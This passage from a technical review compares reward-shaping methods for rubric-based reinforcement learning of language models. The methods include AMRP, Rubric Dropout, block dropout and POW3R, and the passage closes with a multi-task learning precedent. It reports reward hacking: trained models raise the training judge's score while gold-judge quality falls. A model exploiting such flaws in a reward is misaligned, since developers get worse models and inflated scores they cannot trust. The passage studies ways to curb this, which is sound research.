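AMRP worked with GRPO even though GRPO can cancel small weights in groups with no correct answer. This model could already solve more than half of the test problems, so such groups were probably less common than in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

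On questions that required citations, AMRP scored higher than the equal sum on both correctness and citation quality. For Llama-3.1-8B, correctness rose from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. In open-ended chat, the gains were about half a point. The chat scores came from the same reward model that supplied the training rewards, so they show better optimization of the proxy but not necessarily better replies.

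### Leaving out rubric criteria at random

Setting every weight by hand is impractical when there are dozens of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum and the original weights but removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. Testing always uses the full rubric.

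The idea is that a model can't rely on a criterion that may be removed. Suppose one response leads its group by 8 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of eight criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both responses have an average lead of 4 points. But the standard deviation of the lead is 4 for the first response and 1.4 for the second, so the training signal is much noisier for exploiting one criterion than for improving broadly. Yang and colleagues present this as motivation, not as a proven mechanism.

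They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' responses to new questions. The stronger judge's score is the gold score. The table gives the gold score and then the reward–gold gap, both averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Domain and model | Plain sum | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
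|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 / 40.3 | 29.2 / 38.7 | 30.1 / 38.4 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 / 46.9 | 23.9 / 43.2 | 26.2 / 44.4 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 / 50.0 | 18.0 / 50.7 | 16.3 / 52.5 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 / 37.2 | 56.8 / 29.9 | 57.4 / 29.5 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 / 46.6 | 47.0 / 40.1 | 43.7 / 43.2 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 / 48.1 | 36.8 / 45.2 | 37.8 / 43.9 |

Both judges applied the same criteria to the same responses, so the gaps are on a common scale. A stricter gold judge would produce a gap even without hacking, so Yang and colleagues look at how the scores diverge during training. With the plain sum on the 8B medical model, the gold score peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72.

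Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With the plain sum, the 8B model's gold score on science peaked at 67.5 and fell to about 46 by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8 and fell to about 53. Stopping the plain-sum run near its peak, at around step 200, would have given a better model than either full run. A developer would need the gold judge to find that point, and it costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, but they wouldn't need to run it often.

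The medical gains may be due to chance. Almost every result comes from a single training run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. Its gold score was 26.2 in one run, which the table uses, and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 for the plain sum. The 8B science model's gain of about 7 points is less likely to be due to chance.

The same two runs affect the evidence for a refinement called block dropout, which removes similarly worded criteria together. If a rubric states one requirement three times, dropping half the criteria independently removes all three copies only about 12.5% of the time, while dropping them as a block removes all three 50% of the time. Block dropout's gold score was 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout's in all six combinations of domain and model size. But the largest gain, 25.9 against 23.1, comes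 from the later runs of the 4B medical model. In the earlier runs, block dropout scored lower, 25.1 against 26.2.

Changing the weights did worse than dropping criteria. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ, scored 27.0 on the 8B medical model, below the plain sum's 28.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit. Their version left out two features of the original method, so this isn't a full test of POW3R. Tripling the weight of critical medical criteria didn't help in the ProRubric study either.

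Yang and colleagues did not compare dropout with a gate or with grouped criteria. Dropout still lets the remaining criteria compensate for one another, so it may be possible to combine it with either approach.

### A precedent in multi-task learning

Researchers had a similar debate about training one network on several tasks. The simplest method adds the tasks' losses, which measure error, and minimizes the total. Many papers proposed more elaborate optimizers to keep tasks from interfering with each other. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that the plain sum matched or beat these optimizers in both supervised and reinforcement learning when trained with standard regularization and stabilization techniques. Kurin and colleagues suggest that many of the optimizers work partly as regularizers. Xin, Ghorbani and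 colleagues also found that year that well-tuned sums did as well as the specialized optimizers.

This history is a good reason to distrust any new method that has only been shown to beat an untuned sum. The result may not carry over to reward hacking, though. In multi-task learning, each loss usually measures something the developer wants, so lowering the total is real progress. But when a reward has an exploitable flaw, a better optimizer may find the flaw sooner.

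The alternatives to the weighted sum also differ, in that multi-task optimizers mostly change how a network minimizes several losses, while a gate changes which response gets the highest reward. With graded scores, there may be no set of weights that reproduces the gate's ranking, as the safety-cost example showed.

Supervised learning also supplies the right answer at every step, whatever the network currently predicts, while in reinforcement learning the model learns only from responses it samples. Poorly chosen reward weights early in training can therefore do lasting damage, as they did in the Lagrangian runs on mathematics.
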